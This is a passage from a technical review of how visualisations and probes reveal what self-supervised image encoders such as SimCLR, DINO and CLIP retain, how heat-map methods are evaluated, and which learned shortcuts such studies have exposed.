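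Another of their experiments shows the opposite error. With a DINO encoder and an RCDM both trained on ImageNet, the samples reproduced coloured segmentation masks of street scenes poorly. Bordes and colleagues kept the encoder and trained a new RCDM on such masks, and the samples then matched the originals almost exactly. The representation had therefore contained the information already, but someone applying the rule to the first samples would have concluded that DINO discards it.

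### Where does the invariance appear?

Bordes and colleagues tested whether an encoder trained to match views ignores the cropping and recolouring that produced them, as people often assume. They shifted, zoomed and recoloured pictures, encoded each version, and generated images from both the encoder's output and the projection head's.

Samples from the encoder followed most of the changes. They kept the object's size and background colours, and were in greyscale when the original picture was. Even the animal's pose varied little. Samples from the head varied much more, and generally did not match the original's greyscale or background colour. This experiment avoids the camel problem because it changes the original picture while keeping the generator fixed.

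The difference was clearer for some methods than for others. DINO's head still recorded size, and SimCLR's retained some of the background. For Barlow Twins, the two sets of samples looked much alike, except that the head was less sensitive to colour. These are judgements by eye from few pictures, with only three samples for each change in the main comparison.

Appalaraju, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning*, had found much the same using a deep image prior. Images inverted from MoCo v2's encoder kept most of the colour, shape, location and orientation, while those inverted from its head kept only the most distinctive features. When they trained a version without a head, its encoder also gave poor reconstructions. Because this comparison changes the training, it suggests that the layer next to the loss loses detail and that adding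 a head protects the encoder from that loss of detail.

However, the head's benefit can't depend entirely on learning what to remove, because a head that learns nothing also helps. In the same study, a probe reached 59.2% accuracy on ImageNet when the network was pretrained without a head, 64.4% with an ordinary head, and 62.9% with a head whose random weights never changed.

Probes can check these findings without a generator. Chen and colleagues' results broadly support them, since a probe's accuracy at detecting rotation fell to chance after SimCLR's head. They also added noise and an edge filter to the augmentations. A small network detected the noise with 99.5% accuracy before the head and 59.6% after it, and the filter with 96.6% before and 56.3% after. Guessing would give 50%.

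RCDM's samples suggested that the heads had discarded whether a picture was greyscale, yet Chen and colleagues could still detect this with 97.4% accuracy after SimCLR's head. Their head had more outputs than the usual 128, which may be part of the reason. But a generator's samples can also fail to show information that a probe would find. Suppose 2% of its training pictures are greyscale, and the representation carries a signal that is right 97.4% of the time for both greyscale and colour pictures. When the signal indicates greyscale, it is right only 43% of the time, because colour pictures are so much more common. Even a perfect generator would then produce a mixture of greyscale and colour pictures, and the rule would wrongly count greyscale as discarded.

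In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of changes by applying 30 transformations, such as blur, hue shifts and overlaid icons, to ImageNet pictures. They trained probes to identify which transformation, if any, a picture had undergone. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Their SimCLR network was a large vision transformer with 1,024 outputs before the head and 128 after it.

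| Output | Linear probe | Probe with 128 hidden units | Probe with about 16,000 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 88.2% | 90.7% | 93.6% |
| Projection head | 72.2% | 75.8% | 82.8% |

The head clearly loses information, but a larger probe can still find much of what a linear probe misses after the head. It is more accurate to say that the head weakens these details enough for RCDM's generated pictures to vary.

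Even Bordes and colleagues' own measurements suggest that SimCLR's head doesn't completely ignore augmentations. For one example picture, the generated samples lay closer to the original at the head's output than augmented copies did. If the head ignored the augmentations completely, the copies would have been at almost no distance from the original. However, the augmentations included solarisation, which SimCLR doesn't train on, so the comparison isn't a pure test of trained invariance.

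### Why did colour fade in SimCLR's deeper layers?

Sammani and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the encoder. In an experiment they used to motivate Averaged Transforms, they inverted the third, fourth and fifth layers of a SimCLRv2 ResNet-50. Images from deeper layers were less saturated, which they interpreted as growing invariance to colour. They report that the representations were more invariant than those of the same architecture trained to classify.

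The choice of layers doesn't resolve the conflict, because all three belong to the encoder. If anything, it makes the conflict harder to resolve, since these layers come before the averaging that produces the vector RCDM uses and so should contain at least as much information about colour.

The search itself offers a better explanation. It began with faint random noise, ran for 200 steps, and used two penalties, one on differences between neighbouring pixels and one on extreme pixel values. Both favour dull images when the features don't push strongly for colour. As a simplified case, let $c$ be the saturation of the image, with a true value of 1, and let $w$ be the weight of colour in the feature distance. The search minimises

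$$w(c-1)^2+\lambda c^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{w}{w+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the saturation is 0.9 if $w=9$ but only 0.09 if $w=0.1$. The features determine the colour exactly in both cases, and a probe could recover it from either. The faded image shows only that colour contributes little to the squared distance compared with the penalty. RCDM doesn't have to match features by squared distance, so it can learn to use a small signal if that helps remove the noise.

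Sammani and colleagues compared the contrastive network with the labelled one, which partly controls for the effect of the penalties, since both searches presumably used the same ones. The control is complete only if the two networks' features are on a similar scale. If one network's features are ten times smaller, the matching term is a hundred times smaller, and the same penalty removes far more colour. Appalaraju and colleagues' inversions give another reason to suspect the penalties. They kept most of the colour at the encoder's output with a different image prior, though the network was also different.

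Still, the fading probably reflects a real effect, because contrastive training does seem to make the encoder less sensitive to colour. Rashtchian and colleagues found that SimCLR's encoder was weakest on hue, brightness and saturation, and their probe classified 45% of pictures with one particular hue shift as unaltered. The two results conflict only if "invariant" means that the colour is gone, and the probes show that the encoder's output still contains colour information.

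### Visualising a method that doesn't use augmentations

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applies RCDM to I-JEPA, which is trained without matching augmented views. An encoder processes part of an image, and a second network, the predictor, uses the encoder's output and the positions of several hidden blocks to predict the blocks' representations. These predictions are vectors, so a generator such as RCDM is needed to show them as images.

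The samples showed plausible parts in the right pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, while fine detail and background varied. This method comes closer than most of the others to visualising the pretext task, because the generator decodes the same prediction that the loss is computed on. But the researchers averaged the predicted patch vectors before decoding them. Swapping two patches doesn't change the average, so variation in the samples can't show that the predictor failed to work out the arrangement.

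The I-JEPA paper also compares I-JEPA's encoder with that of MSN, which learns to match augmented and partly masked views of an image. Images generated from MSN's representations varied more in pose, scale and number of objects, and the paper concludes that MSN discards much of the local structure that I-JEPA retains. The encoders also differed in size and patch size, so the training task may not explain all of the difference. On a separate test with simple rendered objects, I-JEPA was far better than DINO, another view-matching method, at judging distance (72.4% against 53.4%) but no better at counting (86.7% against 86.6%). MSN wasn't in that test. Its generated images may accurately show what MSN discards, but they are a poor guide to how view matching affects counting in general.

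### What can the images say about the training objective?

Generated images can show whether the network learned an invariance that the training objective encourages, and at which layer. Researchers can test this by changing one property of the original picture, generating images from the representations before and after the projection head, and seeing which images reflect the change. They should then confirm any apparent loss with a probe.

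A property can vary across the samples even if the training objective didn't remove it from the representation. Bordes and colleagues found that the encoders were insensitive to vertical shifts. Training on random crops could explain this, but so could the architecture. A ResNet averages its last layer over all locations, so a shift would change its output little under almost any training. I-JEPA's samples varied in their backgrounds, although its objective doesn't require invariance to them. Repeating the procedure on an untrained encoder would help separate the effect of training from that of the architecture.

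Finding out why an encoder keeps a property requires changing how it is trained. In one experiment, Bordes and colleagues trained VICReg, a method related to Barlow Twins, with cropping as its only augmentation. The images RCDM generated from the representation of a guitar picture kept the guitar's colours but lost its shape. RCDM made this difference visible, but the evidence that colour augmentation matters comes from training an encoder without it.

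## How is the accuracy of these visualisations tested?

For most trained networks, nobody knows what a correct heat map would look like, so researchers test maps indirectly. They delete pixels, compare the map with outlines drawn by people, randomise the network's weights, or ask people which map they prefer. They developed most of these tests for classifiers trained with labels, and some measure something different when the network has no classes.

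### Deleting pixels from one image or two

A removal test monitors a number as pixels are removed. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of a class. For an encoder, it can be a probe's probability or a similarity. Lin and colleagues used both to test COCOA, which consistently ranked first on the similarity measure. This is expected, because COCOA explains that same similarity, computed with the same corpus and foil. The result shows that the map tracks the similarity, but not that the similarity is worth explaining. The probe's probability is a more independent check, though it also depends on how the probe was trained.

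Sammani and colleagues designed two versions of the test for pairs of images. The simultaneous version deletes the top-ranked pixels from both images, 224 at a time from each, and tracks the similarity of the two damaged images. The conditional version damages one image and compares it with the other, which is left intact, then swaps their roles and averages the results. Insertion reverses the process, starting from blurred images. Sammani and colleagues also measured the average drop, which is how far the similarity falls when the network is given only the highlighted regions.

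These tests used 2,000 ImageNet pictures and five networks. The table shows some of the results for the smaller SimCLRv2 network. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion and drop.

| Method | Insertion, both images | Deletion, both | Drop, both | Insertion, one image | Deletion, one | Drop, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional occlusion | 0.781 | 0.748 | 0.155 | 0.611 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
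| Pairwise occlusion | 0.757 | 0.632 | 0.371 | 0.602 | 0.278 | 0.612 |
| Interaction-CAM (mean) | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.151 | 0.616 | 0.228 | 0.332 |
| Gradient times input | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.048 | 0.558 | 0.102 | 0.931 |
| Averaged Transforms (guided) | 0.901 | 0.915 | 0.050 | 0.680 | 0.075 | 0.807 |

Simple conditional occlusion beat the pairwise method that was meant to improve on it in 25 of 30 comparisons across the five networks. Sammani and colleagues attribute this to the uniform rectangles in the pairwise maps. The pixels within a rectangle have no ranking, so the curve flattens. The test may therefore have penalised maps more for being blocky than for being inaccurate.

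The rankings also vary widely between tests. Gradient times input has the smallest drop in the table when both images are reduced to their highlighted regions, and the largest when only one is. A likely reason is that its maps consist of scattered pixels, so two photographs reduced to similar specks resemble each other more than either resembles an intact photograph. In the extreme case, two images completely erased and filled with the same colour are identical, so their similarity is 1. A map can therefore score well on the simultaneous tests by ruining both images in the same way. This would also explain why Averaged Transforms gets the best score for simultaneous insertion and the worst for simultaneous deletion. Sammani and colleagues instead attribute the gradual simultaneous curves to the context left in both images, which they say is enough to keep them similar.

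The conditional tests avoid this problem and deserve more weight, but they don't agree either. The two gradient methods score best in the table on conditional deletion and worst on conditional drop. Deleting scattered pixels speckles the whole picture, which might disrupt the network whichever pixels are deleted. A random ranking of pixels would show how much of the effect comes from speckling alone. Lin and colleagues included one in their tests, but Sammani and colleagues' tables have none.

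### Damaged images are unlike training images

Similarity can fall because the deleted pixels carried information, or because the hole itself disrupts the network's output. Suppose deleting a dog lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.4, and deleting an equal area of empty sky lowers it to 0.7. Then some of the drop from deleting the dog is probably due to the hole.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) say that occluded pictures resemble outliers, so they fill the gaps from a blurred copy to keep the pictures closer to real photographs. But blurring preserves broad areas of colour, so the test can miss a network's reliance on colour.

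Wickstrøm and colleagues tested whether RELAX is affected by what fills the masked areas, replacing black with random noise that matched the average brightness and spread of the data. The brightest point of the map fell on an object about one to two percentage points less often for SimCLR, and almost as often as before for SwAV. They concluded that the explanations were not affected by masked pictures being unlike normal ones. But noise-filled pictures are also unusual, and the scores measure how well the maps agree with objects, not how the network reacts to damaged pictures.

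The problem should be much smaller for masked autoencoders. Their encoder receives only a quarter of the patches during pretraining, so a removal test can leave patches out without filling the gaps.

### Should a map cover the object?

Gur and colleagues scored their maps of SeLa, SCAN and RotNet against human-drawn outlines of objects. Sammani and colleagues rejected localisation tests. They argue that a classifier has to locate an object to name it, whereas a contrastive network only has to find what two images share. In their experience, a map of a similarity score very rarely covers the whole object in both images.

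The point about contrastive networks is convincing. If two crops share only a dog's ear, a map that covers the whole dog is wrong. But the argument overstates how reliable localisation tests are for classifiers, because a classifier can also recognise a dog from its face alone, or a boat from the water around it.

Part of the disagreement is about what a map is for. Gur and colleagues want a map to show the pixels that the network identifies as belonging to the class. A human-drawn outline is a reasonable target for that when the class is "dog", but less obviously so for one of SeLa's clusters, which need not correspond to any kind of object. Sammani and colleagues want a map to show the pixels that produced the similarity, which no human outline shows. They don't follow this rule consistently, however. They concluded that blurring and darkening harm SimCLRv2 partly because the maps overlapped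 little with the main subjects of the pictures.

A map can match a human outline of an object perfectly and still be wrong about what the network relies on. For example, a map of SCAN's fence cluster would be wrong if it outlined a dog behind the fence. The localisation score measures accuracy only if the network relies on the object, and researchers usually make the map to find out whether it does.

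### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that many heat maps look like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network, and proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer downwards or in one layer at a time while the others stay intact, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A method whose maps stay the same in these tests can't help find faults in what a network has learned.

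Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. In the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of an Inception network were given random weights, although the signed ranking of the pixels barely correlated with the original ranking.

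The bird remained visible because the gradients are multiplied by the image. Suppose four pixels have values of 10, 10, 0 and 0, with the bird in the first two. Random gradients of 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.2 give scores of 5, −3, 0 and 0. The signs are meaningless, but the bird still stands out because only its pixels have nonzero scores.

Gur and colleagues blame saliency bias for these failures. This explains the result for gradient times input well, but the other results less well. Grad-CAM passed even though it multiplies by activations, and Guided Backpropagation failed even though it uses activations only to decide which gradients to let through. If Gur and colleagues are right, AGF should change when the weights do, because it corrects for the bias. Their main text doesn't report a test of this.

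Later work raised several problems with the test itself. One is that noise passes it easily. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly by structural similarity, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+c}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of corresponding patches in the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $c$ is a small constant. With variances of 1 and $c=0.01$, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50, but a covariance of zero gives 0.005. A method that drew random noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues point out that this favours gradient maps, which are noisy to begin with. The choice of measure matters too. By structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation, although the original study counts Grad-CAM as passing.

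Another problem with randomising weights is that a correct map shouldn't always change much. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the network respond to it. Binder and colleagues randomised a VGG-16 from its twelfth layer upwards and found that lakes and grass stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps, while faces and the outline of a fish stayed prominent. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations around each block, so randomising one layer can leave the output largely unchanged. The class scores of a ResNet-34 before and after such a change were clearly correlated.

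They also found that the randomisation test conflicts with removal tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly when the weights were randomised, but substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when pixels were occluded. At least one of the two tests must therefore be a poor way to rank methods.

The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised, and takes this to suggest that they highlight what the model really sees. But maps of pure noise would change just as much, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, although failing it is a reason for suspicion.

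Randomising weights requires no classes, so the test can be applied directly to self-supervised networks. Sammani and colleagues applied it to their pair maps and judged by eye that all of them passed, including a version of Averaged Transforms that uses Guided Backpropagation. The maps became meaningless and then went blank, though a blank map might only mean that the signal had died out in the randomised network. There are no labels to shuffle, but one could shuffle the pretext targets instead, for example by training SimCLR to match crops of unrelated photographs.

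### The untrained network as a control

A network with random weights can also be used to check claims about training. If an untrained network produces the same picture as a pretrained one, the picture is not evidence that the pretrained network learned anything from pretraining.

In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) added up the channels of the last convolutional layer at each location, marked the locations above the average, and used them to predict a box around the object. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 50%. Their map is the same as the one LaFAM displays, apart from the cutoff and the scale.

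| Network | Pictures | Trained with labels | Random weights | Box around the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 51.9% | 48.2% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Birds | 44.8% | 41.8% | 19.1% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 50.9% | 40.5% | 38.8% |
| Vision transformer | Birds | 48.6% | 31.9% | 19.1% |

ImageNet is easy because a single large object fills much of the frame in many of its pictures, and the baseline in the last column shows how easy. The trained ResNet scored 13.1 points above that baseline on ImageNet, but a ResNet with random weights was already 9.4 points above it. The trained transformer scored 12.1 points above the baseline, compared with only 1.7 for a transformer with random weights.

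Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that a series of many ReLU layers is more likely to switch off areas without texture. Replacing ReLU with a sigmoid lowered the random ResNet's score on birds from 41.8% to 22.6%, and shallower networks also did worse. Some smoother functions that suppress negative inputs worked at least as well as ReLU, so the effect doesn't depend on ReLU in particular.

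Given these results, we would need the score for a random ResNet-50 to tell how much of LaFAM's success with SimCLR comes from pretraining. The evidence that pretraining matters is stronger for DINO's attention maps, because Caron and colleagues also tested a transformer with random weights, which scored only about half as well.

The result of the control also depends on the visualisation method. When Cao and Wu used the original class activation method, which weights the channels by the classifier's weights for a class, the random ResNet fell to 33.8% on ImageNet, worse than drawing a box around the whole picture. The trained network reached 52.9%. A map that uses learned weights can therefore show an effect of training that a plain sum of activations does not show.

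Even switching to another standard way of drawing the random weights lowered the ResNet's ImageNet score from 48.2% to 42.2%. The best control is therefore a checkpoint saved before the first step of pretraining, together with a few others initialised from different random draws.

### Building tasks with a known answer

When the maps of a trained and an untrained network agree, the method might be ignoring the weights, or both networks might respond to the same part of the picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the original randomisation tests can't distinguish these possibilities. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map should highlight it for both networks. Many ImageNet pictures have nearly the same problem because they show a single centred object.

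Researchers built tasks in which they knew which part of an image a trained network should use. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always the class of the picture that came from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon. After they trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs, its maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps of a random network, and of one pretrained on ImageNet but not on this task, highlighted both. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test.

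Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye. The network was right only about 77% of the time, so it may not have fully learned the intended rule. It could also have used the baboon to work out which picture to ignore, in which case a correct map would give the baboon some weight. This kind of test still has a great advantage over outlines, because the design of the task determines the right answer, rather than a person's view of what the subject is.

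The ambiguity they identified affects how we judge the method, but an untrained network still works as a control. Whichever explanation is right, a map that looks the same without training can't show what training did.

The same approach works for comparisons of images. Eberle and colleagues' digit-matching network is one example, since they knew which digits it should connect. For a contrastive encoder, a researcher could paste the same sticker onto two unrelated photographs, train the network to match pictures by their stickers alone, and check whether the pair maps highlight the stickers. Success would show that a method can recover a simple rule, but it would be weaker evidence that the method is accurate for networks trained with ordinary SimCLR, which may combine many cues and for which nobody knows the right answer.

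### Asking people which map they prefer

Wickstrøm and colleagues asked 13 people to choose among six maps for each of ten pictures. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, and a version of RELAX that deletes uncertain pixels received 29. Three gradient methods received 9, 8 and 4, and a map of random noise received 1. Some participants said they preferred RELAX because it highlighted objects, while the gradient maps highlighted edges.

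The preference is clear, although it comes from repeated votes by a few people on the same few pictures. The main limitation is that the researchers asked participants to pick the map that best matched how they themselves would explain the important content of the picture, which they could do without knowing that a network existed. Like a localisation test, the study therefore measures how plausible the maps are to people, and it can't show that RELAX is more accurate about SimCLR. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that most participants came from one country and that people had to choose a map even when they agreed with none.

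A more informative study would test whether the maps help people predict the network's behaviour. For instance, researchers could show participants the maps for one picture and ask which of two altered copies the encoder will place closer to the original. The encoder's similarity scores would provide the right answer.

### Do better explanation scores go with better networks?

Sammani and colleagues also compared explanation scores with the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet. For the occlusion methods, the correlation was 0.75 with insertion scores and 0.65 with average drop. If this relationship were reliable, it would suggest that networks with more explainable similarities also learn better representations.

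The researchers acknowledge that five networks are too few to establish this. If each network counts as one data point, a correlation of at least 0.75 in either direction would arise by chance about 14% of the time, and one of at least 0.65 about 23% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.75 runs from about −0.4 to 0.98. For the other families of methods, the researchers excluded SimSiam as an outlier, leaving only four networks.

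These scores are also hard to compare across networks. Barlow Twins had the lowest simultaneous insertion score of the five networks with every one of the 17 methods and variants in the tables. It is unlikely that all 17 explained Barlow Twins badly. Its similarities probably respond differently to damaged pictures, perhaps because its training didn't use cosine similarity. An explanation score therefore reflects the network as well as the map, and a correlation with accuracy could come entirely from the network. The five networks also differ in architecture and width, either of which could affect both the explanation score and the accuracy.

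## Which learned shortcuts have visualisations exposed, and was their cause established?

Some visualisations have revealed that a network gets the right answer for a poor reason, such as matching two photographs of fish because both show a person. Researchers can test whether the network depends on such a feature by altering the picture or the trained network. Finding out what in the pretraining caused that dependence usually requires a new training run.

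### Text on X-rays and trucks

Kauffmann and colleagues looked for Clever Hans effects, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. They used BiLRP, which traces the similarity of two images to pairs of regions. Their study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of them work.

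PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on medical scans and their captions, so it too is label-free only in a loose sense. For pairs of chest X-rays from COVID patients, BiLRP traced the similarity between the model's representations to text-like annotations on the scans, not to signs of disease.

A linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representation detected COVID with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The COVID-negative test scans came from two collections. The classifier was right about all 45 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) but wrong about 10 of the 25 (40%) from a more varied collection on GitHub. Because there were so few GitHub scans, the 95% confidence interval for that error rate is wide, from about 23% to 59%.

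The labelled data also made these mistakes more likely. In the training set, 62% of the GitHub scans were COVID-positive and none of the NIH scans were, so a classifier could do well by recognising a scan's source. Annotations are one clue to the source, and image quality or scanner type could be others. The false positives therefore don't show how much of the problem came from PubMedCLIP's pretraining.

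The evidence is better for the original CLIP. BiLRP linked a small text logo in the corner of one ImageNet picture of a garbage truck to the same logo in another. Kauffmann and colleagues then pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test pictures of eight kinds of truck. A linear classifier on CLIP dropped from 85.0% to 80.5% accuracy, and in 43 of its 78 errors it mistook another kind of truck for a garbage truck. Classifiers on SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a network trained with labels lost less than one percentage point.

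They also removed the channels that responded most to text from an early layer of CLIP. Removing five restored the accuracy on pictures with logos to 85.0%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures of trucks was 85.2%. Removing 20 lowered both to 81.2%, presumably because some of those channels also helped to classify the pictures. This experiment shows that the text-sensitive channels caused the errors, and that the classifier didn't need the five for ordinary pictures of trucks.

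Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned to detect text because text in a picture often helps to match the picture with its caption. This is plausible, but they used already-trained networks and didn't train a version of CLIP without such captions to test it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored the logos, but they differ from CLIP in both their training pictures and their task, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

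### People in fish photographs

BiLRP traced the similarity between two photographs of coho salmon mostly to the people holding the fish. CLIP responded to faces, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins to bodies, whereas the network trained with labels focused on the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to distinguish 16 kinds of fish, and measured accuracy separately on pictures with people. They reweighted the classes in this group so that a person's presence no longer helped to identify the fish.

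| Network | All pictures | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The main text emphasises the falls for SimCLR and Barlow Twins in the "with people" column. The last column, from the supplement, makes SimCLR's fall less convincing. Every picture belongs to one of the two groups, so only the change in class weights can put both scores below the overall score. SimCLR lost an average of 3.7 points across the two groups, hardly more than the labelled network's 3.2. The case is stronger for Barlow Twins, which lost 7.5 points on pictures with people and only 2.0 on the rest.

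On pictures with people, SimCLR and Barlow Twins each made over 70% of their errors by assigning the picture to one of the six classes in which people appear most often, compared with 55.4% for the labelled network. The classifiers therefore probably used people as a clue, although SimCLR's overall accuracy barely shows it.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the focus on people to random cropping. A person in the centre of a photograph is likely to appear in both crops, so the network can reliably use the person to match them. The same reasoning might explain why these networks ignored logos in the corners. But labelled networks usually train on random crops too, so cropping could have this effect only in combination with a task that rewards matching the crops.

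This explanation is inferred from comparing finished networks. One could test it by retraining SimCLR with crops that favour the edges of photographs and checking whether people become less important in the BiLRP maps and the classifier's errors. Removing the crops altogether would be less informative, because the network would learn too little. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained a contrastive network with flipping as the only augmentation, and a probe reached 7.3% on ImageNet. Adding crops of varying position and size raised this to 36.8%.

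### Matching pictures by their backgrounds

Zhao and colleagues focused mainly on backgrounds, in networks that had learned to colour greyscale pictures, predict rotations, or tell each training picture from all the others. For many misclassified pictures, the nearest neighbours in representation space had a similar background but a different object. Gradient maps, made through a linear classifier trained with labels, also highlighted the background, whereas a supervised network's maps highlighted the object. However, choosing pictures that the self-supervised networks got wrong biases the comparison against them, and it can't show how often they rely on backgrounds in general.

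They blamed the pretext tasks, which treat all parts of a picture alike and don't require the network to find the object. To fix this, they automatically cut out the main object, pasted it onto a new background, and trained the network to match the result with other versions of the same picture. They report improvements of 3–6% on ImageNet, although with one of the simpler ways of finding the object, accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 57.8%.

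The improvement shows that training against reliance on backgrounds helps, but it doesn't establish what caused that reliance. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds also makes the training pictures more varied, which might help for other reasons.

In *CASTing Your Model*, Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues trained MoCo on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. Their Grad-CAM maps showed cases in which MoCo matched two crops of a dog by the grass around it. They distinguished two possible causes. One was that random crops of a busy scene often show different objects, or none, which leaves only the background to match. The other was that nothing in the loss rewards using the object even when both crops contain it.

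Their method, CAST, has a remedy for each. It first finds the salient region of every picture, meaning the part that stands out, with an algorithm that needs no human labels. It then requires each crop to include at least 20% of that region. It also adds a loss that trains the network's own heat map. To calculate this loss, CAST hides everything outside the salient region in one crop and makes a Grad-CAM map of the other crop that explains the match between them. With $G$ for this map and $M$ for the salient region in the same crop, the extra loss is

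$$L_{\text{att}}=1-\frac{G\cdot M}{\|G\|\,\|M\|}$$

Suppose a crop has four locations and a dog fills the first two, so $M=(1,1,0,0)$. A map of $(2,0,2,0)$, half on the dog and half on the grass, has a loss of 0.5. A map of $(2,0,0,0)$, which covers only the dog's head, has a loss of 0.29. The loss is zero only if the map covers the whole dog evenly and nothing else. CAST therefore penalises a network for recognising a dog by its head alone, even though that isn't a shortcut in the usual sense.

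Selvaraju and colleagues tested the networks on a set of pictures with altered backgrounds, using a linear classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Measure | MoCo | With constrained crops | With constrained crops and map loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of map and salient region | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on original pictures | 72.6% | 74.8% | 77.3% |
| Accuracy with a background from a random class | 30.4% | 39.1% | 39.9% |
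| Accuracy with the object on black | 30.4% | 33.7% | 43.3% |
| Accuracy with only a tiled background | 12.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% |

Constraining the crops produced nearly all of the improvement on pictures with random backgrounds but didn't change the overlap between the maps and the salient regions, so the overlap alone would have missed the effect of the crops. Adding the map loss raised the overlap to 0.41, but the loss trains the network to increase this overlap, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the loss changed what the network could recognise. The improvement for objects on black backgrounds is better evidence of that change.

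Selvaraju and colleagues also say that CAST learns fewer background correlations, citing slight drops in accuracy, of 0.03 to 0.66 points, when no object was visible. The network seems to have become better at using objects without losing much of its information about backgrounds.

Of these experiments, CAST comes closest to testing Kauffmann and colleagues' explanation, because it shows that the choice of crops affects which features a contrastive network relies on. But it doesn't establish why SimCLR responds to people in fish photographs. A person holding a fish would probably count as salient, so CAST's crops might even make the person easier for the network to use as a cue.

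### Colour fringes from camera lenses

Researchers have tested the cause of an older shortcut more thoroughly. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict which of eight positions, such as "above" or "lower left", one patch of a photograph occupied relative to another. They left gaps between the patches and shifted them slightly so that the network couldn't solve the task by following a line from one to the other.

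Displaying each patch's nearest neighbours showed that some patches matched others from the same place in the frame, regardless of content. The cause was chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts. Some cameras shrink one colour, usually green, towards the centre of the picture, leaving green and magenta fringes whose direction indicates where a patch was. A network can use these fringes to work out how two patches are arranged without recognising anything in them.

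To check that a network could learn this cue, Doersch and colleagues trained one to predict the absolute position of a patch. On the tenth of pictures where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green–magenta component from every pixel by projecting out the direction $a=(-1,2,-1)$ in red, green and blue:

$$p'=p-\frac{a\cdot p}{a\cdot a}\,a$$

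For example, the projection turns a green pixel of (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) into a grey one of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The error rose to 0.321, so the projection removed a little over half of the network's advantage. The rest could come partly from ordinary content, such as sky at the top, and partly from selecting the best tenth.

For their main network, they used either this projection or a second remedy, which randomly drops two of the three colour channels. They didn't report how well the network transferred to other tasks without a remedy, so their study shows that the shortcut existed but not how much harm it did.

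Noroozi and Favaro measured the harm from shortcuts in a related task in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016). Their network had to work out how nine tiles of a picture had been shuffled. They retrained it with one precaution against shortcuts removed at a time, then reused each version to detect objects in VOC pictures.

| Precaution left out | Puzzles solved | Object detection score |
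|---|---|---|
| Gaps between tiles | 98% | 47.7 |
| Equalising brightness and contrast | 90% | 43.5 |
| Shifting the colour channels | 89% | 51.1 |
| None | 88% | 52.6 |

Leaving out any of the precautions made the puzzle easier and the representation worse, as one would expect from a shortcut. Colour fringes lowered the representation's score by only 1.5 points, although the network also trained on some greyscale pictures, which may have limited the damage. Differences in brightness and contrast lowered the score by 9.1 points but raised the share of solved puzzles by only two points, so success on the pretext task is a poor guide to how harmful a shortcut is.

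Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, found that a remedy can also reduce accuracy more than the shortcut does. They retrained a patch-position network with different colour treatments and averaged its later accuracy on birds and cars. Dropping colour channels lowered the average from 72.62% without treatment to 71.03%, with most of the loss on birds, which people often identify by colour. Blurring the colours while leaving the brightness sharp removes the fringes but keeps most of the colour information, and raised the average to 73.06%.

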